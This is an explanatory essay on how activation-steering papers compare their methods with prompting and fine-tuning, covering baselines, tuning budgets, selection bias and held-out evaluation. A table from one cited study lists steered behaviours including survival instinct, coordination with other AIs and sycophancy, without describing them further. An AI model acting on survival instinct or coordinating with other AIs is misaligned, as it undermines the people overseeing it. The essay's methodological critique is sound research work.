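# Baselines, tuning and selective reporting in research on steering language models

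## What does a steering paper compare, and which choices can be tuned?

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal state while it runs, without changing its weights or the text the user typed. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic, or to work a chosen topic into every answer. The two established alternatives are prompting, which asks for the wanted behaviour in words, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights using examples of that behaviour. Papers that propose a steering method often claim an advantage over at least one of them.

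Papers disagree about whether steering controls a model's behaviour better than prompting does. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded that steering and closely related methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark on which a prompt beat every steering method they tried. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their comparisons, and judging those comparisons takes some knowledge of what a steering method does and how many tunable settings it has.

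### The basic operation

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model common in this literature, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update from these numbers and adds it to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model picks its next token from the residual stream after the last layer.

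Steering interferes partway up. The most popular version adds one fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is the steering strength, which papers also call the coefficient, factor or multiplier. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 gives the unsteered model. The layers above then use h′ in place of h.

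Suppose a researcher wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, a topic Wu and colleagues use to illustrate their benchmark, while still answering the user's question. If the user asks how natural selection works, a good steered answer explains natural selection and mentions the bridge. An answer that does only one of these fails.

The researcher needs a v that stands for the bridge, and the usual recipe is the difference in means:

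v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

The researcher collects texts that mention the bridge and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at the chosen layer. Subtracting the second set's average activation from the first's cancels whatever the sets share, and what remains should be the concept, meaning the topic, trait or behaviour being studied. For each concept, Wu and colleagues use 72 responses in which GPT-4o-mini worked the concept into an answer, and 72 ordinary responses that the model under test gave to other instructions. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as topic, and some of the difference in author could end up in v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, match the texts more closely. They pair two copies of a multiple-choice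 question, one followed by the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other by the opposite letter, and average the difference in activation at the answer letter over many such pairs.

### What an author can choose

The formula leaves many choices open, including which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effect around layer 13. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports the best results at layer 15 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and at layer 29 in the 70-billion one. Other researchers don't search for the best layer. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one layer per model, about halfway up, for all the personality traits it covers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use layer 20 for all single-layer methods in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2,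 which is 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the larger.

Strength matters at least as much. The useful range can be narrow, as in the samples that Wu and colleagues print for the natural selection question, where the concept is "positive sentiments" and the vector is learned by training. At a strength of 0.2, the model explains variation and mutation without any particular joy. At 1.0, it describes birds in a sunlit meadow but still discusses evolution. At 1.2, it writes about a picnic instead. At high enough strengths the text becomes incoherent, which for the Llama 3 models in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* happened beyond about 10 in either direction. These numbers are not directly comparable across papers, because the size of activations varies by layer and model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the size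 of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation size at that layer.

Researchers also choose which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while others add it only at the last token of the question, in the hope that the effect carries over to later tokens. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering at every token can work better but reduces general ability more. Position also matters when building the vector. *Persona Matters* computes three versions, from the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the final prompt token, and uses the response version.

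An author also chooses the example set (its size, its source, whether the examples come in matched pairs) and the method of extraction. Instead of subtracting means, an author can train a classifier to tell the two piles apart and use its weights as v, or learn v directly by gradient descent. An author can also pick a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to split activations into many features, each of which can serve as a steering vector.

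Each layer can be combined with each strength, so the number of possible settings grows quickly. Raj scans all layers at two strengths, then tries nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. On a 32-layer model, that is more than a hundred settings for a single behaviour. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings an author tries for it, together with the data and scoring used to choose among them.

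Prompts can be tuned too, although papers discuss this less. An author can reword the request, add worked examples to it, or move it between the user's message and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that chat models read first. Panickssery and colleagues use the system prompt, after worked examples had less effect in early trials. Wu and colleagues have a language model write a prompt for each concept, with or without examples, and place it before the user's instruction. Wording alone can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt written by a language model with a fixed instruction on the smaller Gemma model. On a scale from 0 to 2, the written prompt raised the presence of the concept by 0.96 and the fixed one by 0.77. The written prompt reduced relevance to the user's question by 0.11, and the fixed one by 0.30.

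The main choices in fine-tuning are the training data, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of training steps. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Its rank, which is also tunable, limits how complicated a change the added weights can make. For LoRA on the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues searched over four learning rates and five training lengths, from 3 to 48 passes through the data. Panickssery and colleagues report one learning rate and one pass for their fine-tuning baseline.

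### Scoring the outputs and choosing the settings

Reading answers for 500 concepts by hand is impractical, so most of these papers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of the methods under test. The scores depend heavily on what the judge is asked to rate. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour they displayed. The rapturous paragraph about the bridge would score very high on that scale alone. They limited their steering strengths separately, after they saw text quality drop.

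Wu and colleagues have a judge give three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. They combine the scores with the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An answer that explains natural selection well and mentions the bridge awkwardly might score 1, 2 and 2, for an overall 1.5. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 2, 0 and 2, for an overall 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. They use separate scores because a judge asked a single combined question tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

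LLM judges need checking, and *PERSONA* (2026) compares its judges with human experts and with judges from other organisations. Published scores can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues score the picnic answer as containing none of the concept and being fully on topic, which does not fit its text. These scores are identical to those of the weakly steered answer before it, so they look like a copying mistake.

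Careful researchers choose settings using scores on one set of examples, the selection set, and report scores on another, the held-out set. In the bridge example, with the design of Wu and colleagues, the researcher splits ten instructions in half. The model answers the first five at each of 14 strengths, the judge scores the answers, and the researcher keeps the strength with the best overall score. The published number comes from the other five instructions at that strength. Without the split, some of the luck that helped that strength score best would inflate the published number.

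Data described as "held-out" may still be used for tuning. Panickssery and colleagues keep 50 questions per behaviour out of the construction of the vector, but use them to choose the best layer. Yang and colleagues choose each method's strength on the full evaluation set and acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic. Raj uses separate data for building the vector, for choosing layer and strength, and for the final test, and does not choose again if the final test goes badly. The behavioural gains mostly carried over to fresh data, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between gains on the selection data and on fresh data. But when the loss on three tests of general ability was limited to one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still showed a behavioural gain and stayed within the limit on fresh data.

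### Four comparisons

A baseline is any method against which an author compares a new one. Steering papers draw on four kinds, and they support different claims.

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one shows whether the intervention has an effect, and it is also the right way to measure damage to fluency or general ability. But it provides the weakest evidence that a method is good. A model explaining natural selection will practically never mention the Golden Gate Bridge unprompted, so almost any method of steering toward the bridge will beat this baseline. The comparison also doesn't show that the direction of v matters, since a random vector of the same length might disturb the output too. Raj therefore adds random vectors of matching length, and vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, as controls.

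Comparing steering methods with each other shows which recipe for v, or which way of applying it, works better under equal conditions. All of them could still do worse than adding "mention the Golden Gate Bridge in your answer" to the prompt, so this comparison can't show whether any of them is worth using.

Comparing steering with a prompt tests whether steering works better than asking the model for the behaviour. The result holds only for the prompt used, and a poorly written prompt makes steering look better. The comparison also doesn't test some of steering's other possible advantages, such as the ability to strengthen a behaviour gradually.

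Comparing steering with fine-tuning tests whether steering gets as much out of labelled examples as ordinary training does. The result depends on how well the researchers fine-tuned the model and on whether they count computing time. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to build a steering vector, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune.

One set of results from Panickssery and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. For each behaviour, they measured the average probability, over 50 test questions, that Llama 2 13B Chat gives to the answer showing that behaviour, with a steering strength of 1 and a system prompt asking for the behaviour.

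| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered | Prompted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

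Steering raises six of the seven behaviours compared with the unsteered model. It beats the prompt on four and loses to it on three. Adding steering to the prompt beats the prompt alone on five, and Panickssery and colleagues emphasise this combined effect. All three results are true, but they support different claims (that steering works, that it beats prompting, and that it adds something to prompting), so a reader who sees only one will get a different idea of the method. The figures also come from one prompt wording and one steering strength, and a better choice of either could move the middle columns up or down.

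Critics of steering research argue that too many papers test a new method against weak baselines, such as the unsteered model or a prompt that nobody tried to improve. They also say that researchers tune unequally, trying dozens of layers and strengths for their own method but only one setting for the methods they compare it with. Their third complaint is that papers report selectively, showing only the behaviours, layers and models on which steering did well, or an average that hides how widely the results vary.

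## Which baselines do steering papers use?

We can partly check the complaint about weak baselines by counting how many steering papers compare their method with prompting or fine-tuning, and looking at the results of those comparisons. Wehner and colleagues collected these numbers for their survey and used them to conclude that steering tends to beat both alternatives.

### How the survey counted

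They ran their search in September 2024, starting from three early steering papers and the later work that cites them. They also searched by keyword and followed up the references in the papers they found. They aimed for complete coverage up to the end of August 2024 and included some later papers. For every paper that tested steering against another way of controlling the model, they recorded which one changed the behaviour more effectively. They averaged the results when a paper covered several tasks. When a paper tried several prompts or several kinds of fine-tuning, they took the best one, which if anything favours the baselines over steering.

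Besides prompting and fine-tuning, they counted comparisons with decoding methods. Decoding methods change the probabilities of the candidate next tokens, for example by contrasting the predictions of two models, without modifying the activations.

| Steering against | Steering better | Equal | Steering worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Decoding methods | 5 | 0 | 2 |

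Steering wins about seven comparisons in ten, but the reported counts are slightly inconsistent. In the text, Wehner and colleagues count 24 papers for prompting and 25 for fine-tuning, one fewer than the table in each case, and their appendix names only 19 different papers for prompting. That list omits AXBENCH, which they describe as a win for prompting, and Panickssery and colleagues' comparison with system prompts. These inconsistencies don't change which side comes out ahead, but a reader can't reconstruct the 18 wins from the published list.

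Wehner and colleagues count methods such as ReFT as steering, though they acknowledge that these are close to fine-tuning. ReFT trains a small added module on examples of the desired output. When it beats LoRA, they record a win for steering over fine-tuning, although many readers would call both methods fine-tuning. Most of the wins are also for strength of effect alone. Only seven of the 25 comparisons with prompting measured the harm to the model's general abilities (steering did better in four and worse in two). In the other 18, a steered model might show more of the target behaviour but write worse.

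Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons come from papers about steering, which biases the count in steering's favour. Of the 87 papers they classified by purpose, 60 were written to improve steering methods, 22 to apply them and only three to evaluate them.

The same bias appears in comparisons between steering methods. Some methods read a steering vector from recorded activations, and others learn one by training. Ackerman and the teams of Yin, Cai and Cao each proposed a trained method and reported that it beat activation reading. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues found no opposite results from researchers who propose activation-reading methods, probably because those researchers didn't compare their methods with trained ones. In the two comparisons the survey calls unbiased, the better method depended on the task. Konen and colleagues found activation reading better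 at changing a text's sentiment, while the AXBENCH team found trained vectors better at inserting concrete topics. "Unbiased" is too generous a label for AXBENCH, since its lead researchers had published ReFT, a trained method, the year before.

Wehner and colleagues add that researchers often compare new methods only with early ones that other methods have since outperformed. They conclude that the field lacks a benchmark that could show which method works best in which situation.

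### What four early papers compared

The count gives every comparison the same weight, but the comparisons in the papers that started the field differ considerably. Four of these papers appeared between June and December 2023. The survey's search started from three of them, and the fourth, by Panickssery and colleagues, supplied one of the most widely used steering methods.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds a steering vector from the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations near the start of the user's text. The demonstrations on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, mostly compare the steered model with the unsteered one. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contain wedding-related words, against about 2%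 without it.

Turner and colleagues also tried a prompt, putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence of a web-text sample. The prompt and the vector made wedding-related sentences easier for the model to predict by similar amounts. On unrelated sentences, the prompt raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. Their test was meant to check whether steering is just an indirect way of inserting a word, and the results are good evidence that it isn't. The test provides little evidence about how steering compares with a written instruction.

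In the October 2024 revision of their paper, Turner and colleagues test steering for toxicity and sentiment on Meta's OPT and Llama 3 models and compare it with more baselines. They copied many of the baseline figures, including those for prompting, from a 2023 paper by Pei, Yang and Klein, which proposed a decoding method called PREADD. In the toxicity test, the model continues 1,000 short texts and an automatic classifier scores the results, with lower scores better. Unsteered OPT scores 0.134, steering lowers this to 0.112, and the prompt raises it to 0.200. The prompt is a weak baseline because it does worse than no prompt.

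Different sampling settings may explain some of that gap. Turner and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely candidates, which together held 30% of the probability, and they penalised repetition. Pei and colleagues sampled from all tokens with no repetition penalty, which tends to produce more erratic text.

In the sentiment test, the model must continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. Success is the share of continuations that a classifier labels as having switched sentiment, and disfluency measures how improbable the text is under another language model (lower is better).

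| Method | Success, positive to negative | Disfluency | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 0.175 | 9.0 | 0.445 | 9.4 |
| Prompt, OPT | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| Steering, OPT | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 21.0 |
| FUDGE (decoding) | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| PREADD, OPT | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| Unsteered Llama 3 | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.1 |
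| Steering, Llama 3 | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues claim the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but their score of 0.669 comes from Llama 3, a newer model than the competing methods used. When PREADD and steering both run on OPT, PREADD succeeds more often in both directions, although its text is about three times as disfluent. FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to guide the choice of tokens, also beats steering at turning positive reviews negative, with nearly the same disfluency. Prompting does worse than no prompt at turning negative reviews positive, as it did on toxicity. Turner and colleagues nevertheless cite their "superior results over prompting" as evidence that steering may draw out abilities that prompts can't.

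The paper deliberately leaves out fine-tuning, to compare lightweight methods that need few training updates. It searches over layers and steering strengths for its own method, and its printed demonstrations use prompt pairs found by trial and error. The paper discloses all of this and also prints some failures.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) has the hardest test of the four. The method steers selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) along directions that separate true answers from false ones. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment.

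Li and colleagues compared steering with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, because Bai and colleagues had found it a strong baseline on this benchmark. They also fine-tuned all the model's weights, alternating between the questions and ordinary web text to limit the damage to its general predictions. Each method used the same 5% of the questions, about 41, because no more would fit in the prompt. The scores below are percentages for LLaMA-7B, averaged over three runs.

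| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Few-shot prompting beats steering by six points on the main score and by more than six on multiple choice, where steering barely improves on the unsteered model. Steering beats fine-tuning by seven points on the main score, but it also moves the model's predictions much further from the original model's than fine-tuning does. Adding steering to few-shot prompting raises the main score by two points but does not improve multiple choice.

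This is not clear from the abstract, which highlights a rise from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. That result compares the steered model only with the unsteered one, with no prompting baseline, and uses about half of the benchmark to find the directions, while the earlier test used 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that their method gives "a significant boost in accuracy over current methods", but their few-shot prompting result contradicts this.

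One paper compared steering directions after searching for the best strength for each one. The difference in means scored 42.3, the weights of a trained classifier 34.8 and a random direction 31.2. The unsteered model scored 30.5, so steering in a random direction had almost no effect on the score.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of control to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Wehner and colleagues' survey reports comparisons from the paper between versions of its own approach. For instance, a vector computed for each input clearly beat a fixed one. The survey's lists of prompting and fine-tuning comparisons don't include the paper, and Panickssery and colleagues, writing two months later, list comparisons with system prompts and fine-tuning among their additions to it.

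Panickssery and colleagues wrote system prompts to increase or suppress each of seven behaviours. Steering and prompting each did better on about half of the behaviours when the aim was to increase them, but steering did better at suppression. In Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the steering vector suppressed five behaviours more than the negative prompt did, with the widest gap on refusal (0.56 against 0.74), and did worse on the other two by 0.02 or less. Some of the prompts hardly worked, though. The negative prompt left coordination with other AIs at 0.22, the same as with no prompt, and the prompt that asked for hallucination slightly reduced it. Better wording might have helped in both cases.

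The Llama 2 Chat study dropped few-shot prompting because it did worse than system prompts in early trials. The scores from those trials would have been useful, because few-shot prompting beat steering in Li and colleagues' test on the original LLaMA-7B. Both findings could still be right, since Meta trained Llama 2 Chat to adapt to system prompts, whereas LLaMA-7B had no such training and might get more from examples.

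To compare steering with fine-tuning, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions that they used to build the vectors. The fine-tuned model reached high accuracy on the 50 held-out questions. They then mostly tested whether steering adds anything to the fine-tuned model. On three of the seven behaviours, steering pushed the model further in both directions. Steering towards refusal lowered the refusal score. Steering had its clearest advantage on sycophancy, where its effect carried over to open-ended answers but the effect of fine-tuning did not.

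### A scale of baseline strength

It helps to rank comparisons by how much a win over them would show.

1. The paper compares steering only with the unsteered model.
2. The paper compares steering only with other steering methods.
3. The paper includes one handwritten prompt.
4. The paper includes worked examples in the prompt, or a prompt that a language model wrote for the concept. A win shows that steering beats a prompt that someone put real effort into.
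5. The paper includes a prompt and a fine-tuned model, with both tuned on the same data as the steering method. A win is good evidence that steering itself, and not the extra work spent on it, made the difference.

The scale ranks baselines by effort, and more effort doesn't guarantee a better score. Early trials by Panickssery and colleagues suggest that a level 3 baseline can beat a level 4 one on a particular model. Decoding methods aren't on the scale because few practitioners would see them as the obvious alternative to steering.

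None of the four papers reaches level 5. Turner and colleagues' wedding demonstrations are at level 1, apart from the one-word prompt. Their toxicity and sentiment tests nominally reach level 3, but the prompt does worse than no prompt in two of the three tests, so beating it shows little more than a level 1 comparison would. Zou and colleagues are at level 2, judging by the later papers. Panickssery and colleagues are at level 3, and their fine-tuning run on the same data takes them part of the way to level 5. Li and colleagues reach level 4 and also fine-tune on the same data, though the result in their abstract is at level 1.

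Steering does worse against prompting in these papers as the prompt gets stronger. It beats Turner and colleagues' prompt on every measure of success, does better than Panickssery and colleagues' prompts on roughly half the behaviours and worse on the rest, and does worse than Li and colleagues' worked examples. Three papers on different models and tasks can't establish a trend, and the task could explain Li and colleagues' result. Wehner and colleagues cite two other teams, led by Chen and Wang, that also found that prompting beat steering on truthfulness.

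### What a count of wins leaves out

The survey's table counts a win over any of these baselines equally, whatever its size, so a recorded win can mean little. In Panickssery and colleagues' results, steering beats the positive prompt by 0.68 to 0.66 when scores are averaged over all seven behaviours, as the survey's rule requires. If hallucination, the behaviour for which the prompt backfired, is excluded, the prompt leads by 0.68 to 0.66.

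Researchers' choices of what to compare can also favour steering, even without bad faith. Someone who designs a steering method will probably test it on a behaviour that seems suited to steering, and may set up the rival methods less carefully. If steering then loses to a prompt, the researcher can test whether the two work better together. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that tested such combinations, and in all four the combination beat either method alone. They note that researchers typically run this test when steering has failed to beat the baseline, so a paper can still report a positive result after steering loses.

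Some comparisons that steering lost may never be published. In Wehner and colleagues' survey, 11 more losses would bring steering level with prompting and 13 would bring it level with fine-tuning, but nobody knows whether that many exist. For the seven concepts that researchers steer most often, 83 of 85 experiments report a significant improvement over the unsteered model. Wehner and colleagues advise viewing these results critically because failures are less likely to be published. They add that neutral evaluations often find concepts that steering can't control, as later re-tests of Panickssery and colleagues' method did.

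The choice of model can weaken a baseline too. Of the 229 experiments whose models Wehner and colleagues recorded, 164 used models without preference training, the stage that uses human or AI feedback to make a model more helpful and better at following instructions. Prompting relies on the model following instructions, so it is at a disadvantage on many of these models, however well the prompt is written. The survey doesn't break down the prompting comparisons by type of model, so it is unclear how many of the 18 wins came from models that were poor at following instructions.

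## How does unequal tuning create an apparent advantage?

An appropriate baseline can still lose because nobody tuned it. Suppose a researcher tries 14 steering strengths, keeps the best one, and compares it with a single prompt written in a few minutes. This is a tuning asymmetry, a difference in tuning effort between the proposed method and its baselines. It can favour steering through two separate effects, which need different remedies.

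Selection bias arises because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly the result of luck, so it tends to be too high when researchers report it on the same data they used to select it. Search advantage arises because trying more settings finds better ones. This improvement persists on new data, but the same tuning effort might also have improved the baseline.

### Selection bias

The clearest case is one where the setting makes no difference at all. A researcher tests K strengths that all have the same true average score, μ, so any difference between the measured scores is luck. Each measured score is then

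X = μ + sZ

Here s is the standard error, the typical size of the luck in one measured score, and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The researcher reports the largest of the K scores. Because μ and s are the same for every strength, the largest score comes from the largest Z, and its average value is

μ + s·e(K)

where e(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. The excess, s·e(K), is the selection bias. For a method with only one setting it is zero, because e(1) = 0.

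Wu and colleagues score responses from 0 to 2 and use 14 strengths and five selection instructions. Suppose that steering has a true average of 0.60 at every strength and that scores for single responses have a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error of a five-response average is then 0.80/√5, or 0.36. If the 14 averages are independent and normally distributed, the highest is expected to be about 1.70 standard errors above the true average. This is a bias of 0.61, so the winning strength appears to score 1.21, twice its true value.

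Suppose steering is compared with one prompt whose true average is 0.90. The prompt has no settings to choose among, so its measured score is also 0.90 on average. It is actually better than steering by 0.30 but looks worse by 0.31 on average. Because the prompt's score is noisy too, steering would win only about three comparisons out of four.

| Settings tried | Expected maximum, e(K) | Apparent score when the true score is 0.60 |
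|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |

Five settings are enough to overtake the better prompt. After that the bias grows slowly, so cutting the grid from 40 strengths to 14 reduces it less than scoring more responses does. With 50 instructions instead of five, the standard error falls to 0.11 and the bias for 14 strengths falls to 0.19.

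The real bias is smaller than these figures, because the calculation assumes independent scores. All 14 strengths are tested on the same five instructions, and neighbouring strengths often produce similar text. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 0.61 to 0.43, and a correlation of 0.75 would reduce it to 0.30, which would make steering and the prompt appear equally good. The scale also stops at 2, which rules out the highest scores that a normal distribution would allow. Finally, the weakest strengths do nothing and the strongest produce gibberish, so only a few have a realistic chance of scoring highest, and noise in the other scores rarely matters.

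### Search advantage

Suppose the researcher now has a language model write 14 candidate prompts for the concept. Their true average scores vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the researcher could identify the best prompt with certainty, the expected gain would be 0.10 × 1.70, or 0.17, for a true score of about 1.07. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the spread now describes real differences between prompts, so a baseline with only one prompt misses this expected gain.

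Nobody can pick the best prompt with certainty. Write τ for the standard deviation of true quality and s for the standard error. The expected real gain is then

e(K) · τ² / √(τ² + s²)

This comes to only 0.05 with five instructions per prompt and 0.11 with 50. A researcher who scores 14 prompts on a handful of instructions has technically tuned the prompt but gains little from it.

A steering method gains much more from search than a prompt does, because the true quality of a steering vector varies so much with its strength. A prompt usually does something sensible on the first try, whereas a steering vector at an arbitrary strength may do nothing or ruin the text. Defenders of steering can therefore reasonably argue that some search is part of using the method, but that doesn't justify leaving the prompt untuned.

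### What a held-out set corrects

The winning strength's chance advantage came from the particular instructions in the selection set and from random variation in the model's answers. On new instructions, the effect of chance averages zero for the chosen strength. In the first example, its score therefore falls from 1.21 back to 0.60 on a held-out set, and the prompt beats it by 0.30 on average. Yang and colleagues choose each method's strength on the full evaluation set, so they have no held-out instructions to remove this advantage.

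The part of a tuning gain that comes from finding a better setting carries over to new data. If a researcher scores 14 prompts on five instructions each, the top-scoring prompt has an expected score of 1.53 on those instructions but only about 0.95 on held-out ones. The apparent gain of 0.63 shrinks to a real gain of 0.05. Testing on held-out data therefore gives an unbiased score for a tuned method, but it doesn't correct for a rival method's lack of tuning. If steering tuned over 14 strengths beats one prompt on held-out data, it is better than that prompt, but the best of 14 prompts might still have beaten it.

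A held-out set also does not reveal errors the judge makes consistently. If an LLM judge overrates answers that repeat the concept in every sentence, a search over strengths will tend to select a strength that produces such answers. That strength will also score well on new instructions if the same judge scores the answers.

### One setting per concept or one for all

On a benchmark with 500 concepts, a researcher can pick a strength for each concept, as Wu and colleagues do, or one strength for the whole benchmark. This choice matters most when there is no held-out set. If the researcher picks a strength for each concept, every concept's score has the same expected excess of 0.61. Averaging over 500 concepts shrinks the error bars but not the excess, so the inflated result would look very precise. If the researcher picks one strength for the whole benchmark, each strength's average is based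 on 2,500 responses, which reduces the standard error to 0.016 and the bias to about 0.03.

Scoring on a held-out set leaves only the real gains from tuning. Choosing a strength separately for each concept lets it suit that concept, but the researcher bases each choice on very few responses. The researcher can choose a shared strength reliably, but it can't adapt to each concept. Separate choices also require a much larger search, since testing 14 strengths for each of 500 concepts means scoring 7,000 settings. A prompt written for each concept also adapts to it, but with only one candidate per concept, the researcher has nothing to select.

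### The budgets in one recent paper

Published comparisons are usually more complicated than 14 tries against one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLAS, a method that replaces the fixed steering strength with one that varies by token and layer. At each layer, a set of trained weights computes the strength from the model's activations. The paper compares CLAS with five other ways of controlling a model on 11 tasks and four models, and it describes how it tuned the methods in unusual detail.

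| Method | What the researchers set | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-strength steering | One strength per task and model | 20 |
| DSAS, steering with a gate at each layer | One overall strength per task and model | 40 |
| CLAS | Training settings shared across tasks, plus one learning rate of its own that differs by model family | 1 reported |
| LoRA and ReFT | The same shared training settings | 1, with two larger ranks in an appendix |
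| Prompt | One fixed wording per task | 1 |

The gate in DSAS is a small classifier that sets how much of the strength to apply to each input. Because the gate can only reduce the strength, Hsu and colleagues searched a range twice as wide, and so tried twice as many values. Even with the larger search, DSAS never beat fixed-strength steering by three points or more across three kinds of steering vector and four models, and it scored lower in six of the 12 comparisons.

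In this table, the proposed method, CLAS, had the smaller search, whereas the usual complaint is that the proposed method gets more tuning than its baselines. But counting settings leaves out the weights that CLAS learns by gradient descent, about 131,000 on Llama 3.1 8B, where fixed-strength steering has one number to fit. It also leaves out the search for the steering vectors, which both methods share. That search covered 120 combinations of settings at every layer and used up to 200 labelled prompts that LoRA and ReFT do not use. Hsu and colleagues point out that such labels are much cheaper to collect than the full example answers that fine-tuning needs. Fixed-strength steering took far more computing time to tune, though, at between 35 minutes and three hours per task depending on the model, compared with less than four minutes for CLAS.

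The methods also learned from different signals. Hsu and colleagues chose the fixed strength by generating answers to ten prompts and scoring them with GPT-5 mini as the judge or, on some tasks, by exact match, the same measures they used in the final test. They trained CLAS, LoRA and ReFT to predict example answers. When they instead chose the single fixed strength by how well the steered model predicted example answers, the average score of fixed-strength steering fell by 16 to 28 points, depending on the model, with the steering vectors unchanged. CLAS did far better than fixed-strength steering without help from the judge, which counts in its favour. But LoRA and ReFT might also have improved if the judge had picked their learning rate or training length.

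Hsu and colleagues test all methods on 50 prompts per task that were not used for tuning, so selection bias is not a concern. But they choose the strength for fixed-strength steering from 20 options using only ten prompts, and such a noisy choice can easily miss the best one. They report zero variation between runs for this method because the grid search always gives the same answer, although a different ten prompts could have led to a different strength.

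For fine-tuning, identical settings are not the same as equal tuning. One learning rate can suit one method and handicap another, and Hsu and colleagues themselves found that LoRA and ReFT needed a lower rate at higher ranks. Ten training examples in batches of ten, with at most eight passes through the data, also means at most eight updates to the weights. On ten of the 11 tasks, leaving out one on which LoRA and ReFT almost never succeed, the choice of rank changes the gap considerably:

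| Model | CLAS | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 63.4 |

Hsu and colleagues fairly conclude that higher LoRA ranks bring no consistent gain, and they use rank 1 in the main comparison. But a researcher tuning LoRA would choose a rank for each model. If LoRA uses the best of the three ranks, CLAS's lead on Qwen shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.1, and CLAS loses by more on the smallest model. Choosing the rank on these test scores would introduce a little selection bias in LoRA's favour.

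Results with larger training sets also suggest that fine-tuning could have done better. With 100 examples, LoRA beat CLAS on two of the four models, but its score fell on all four when the training set grew to 450. More data should rarely hurt a well-tuned method, so the fixed settings were probably a poor fit for the larger set.

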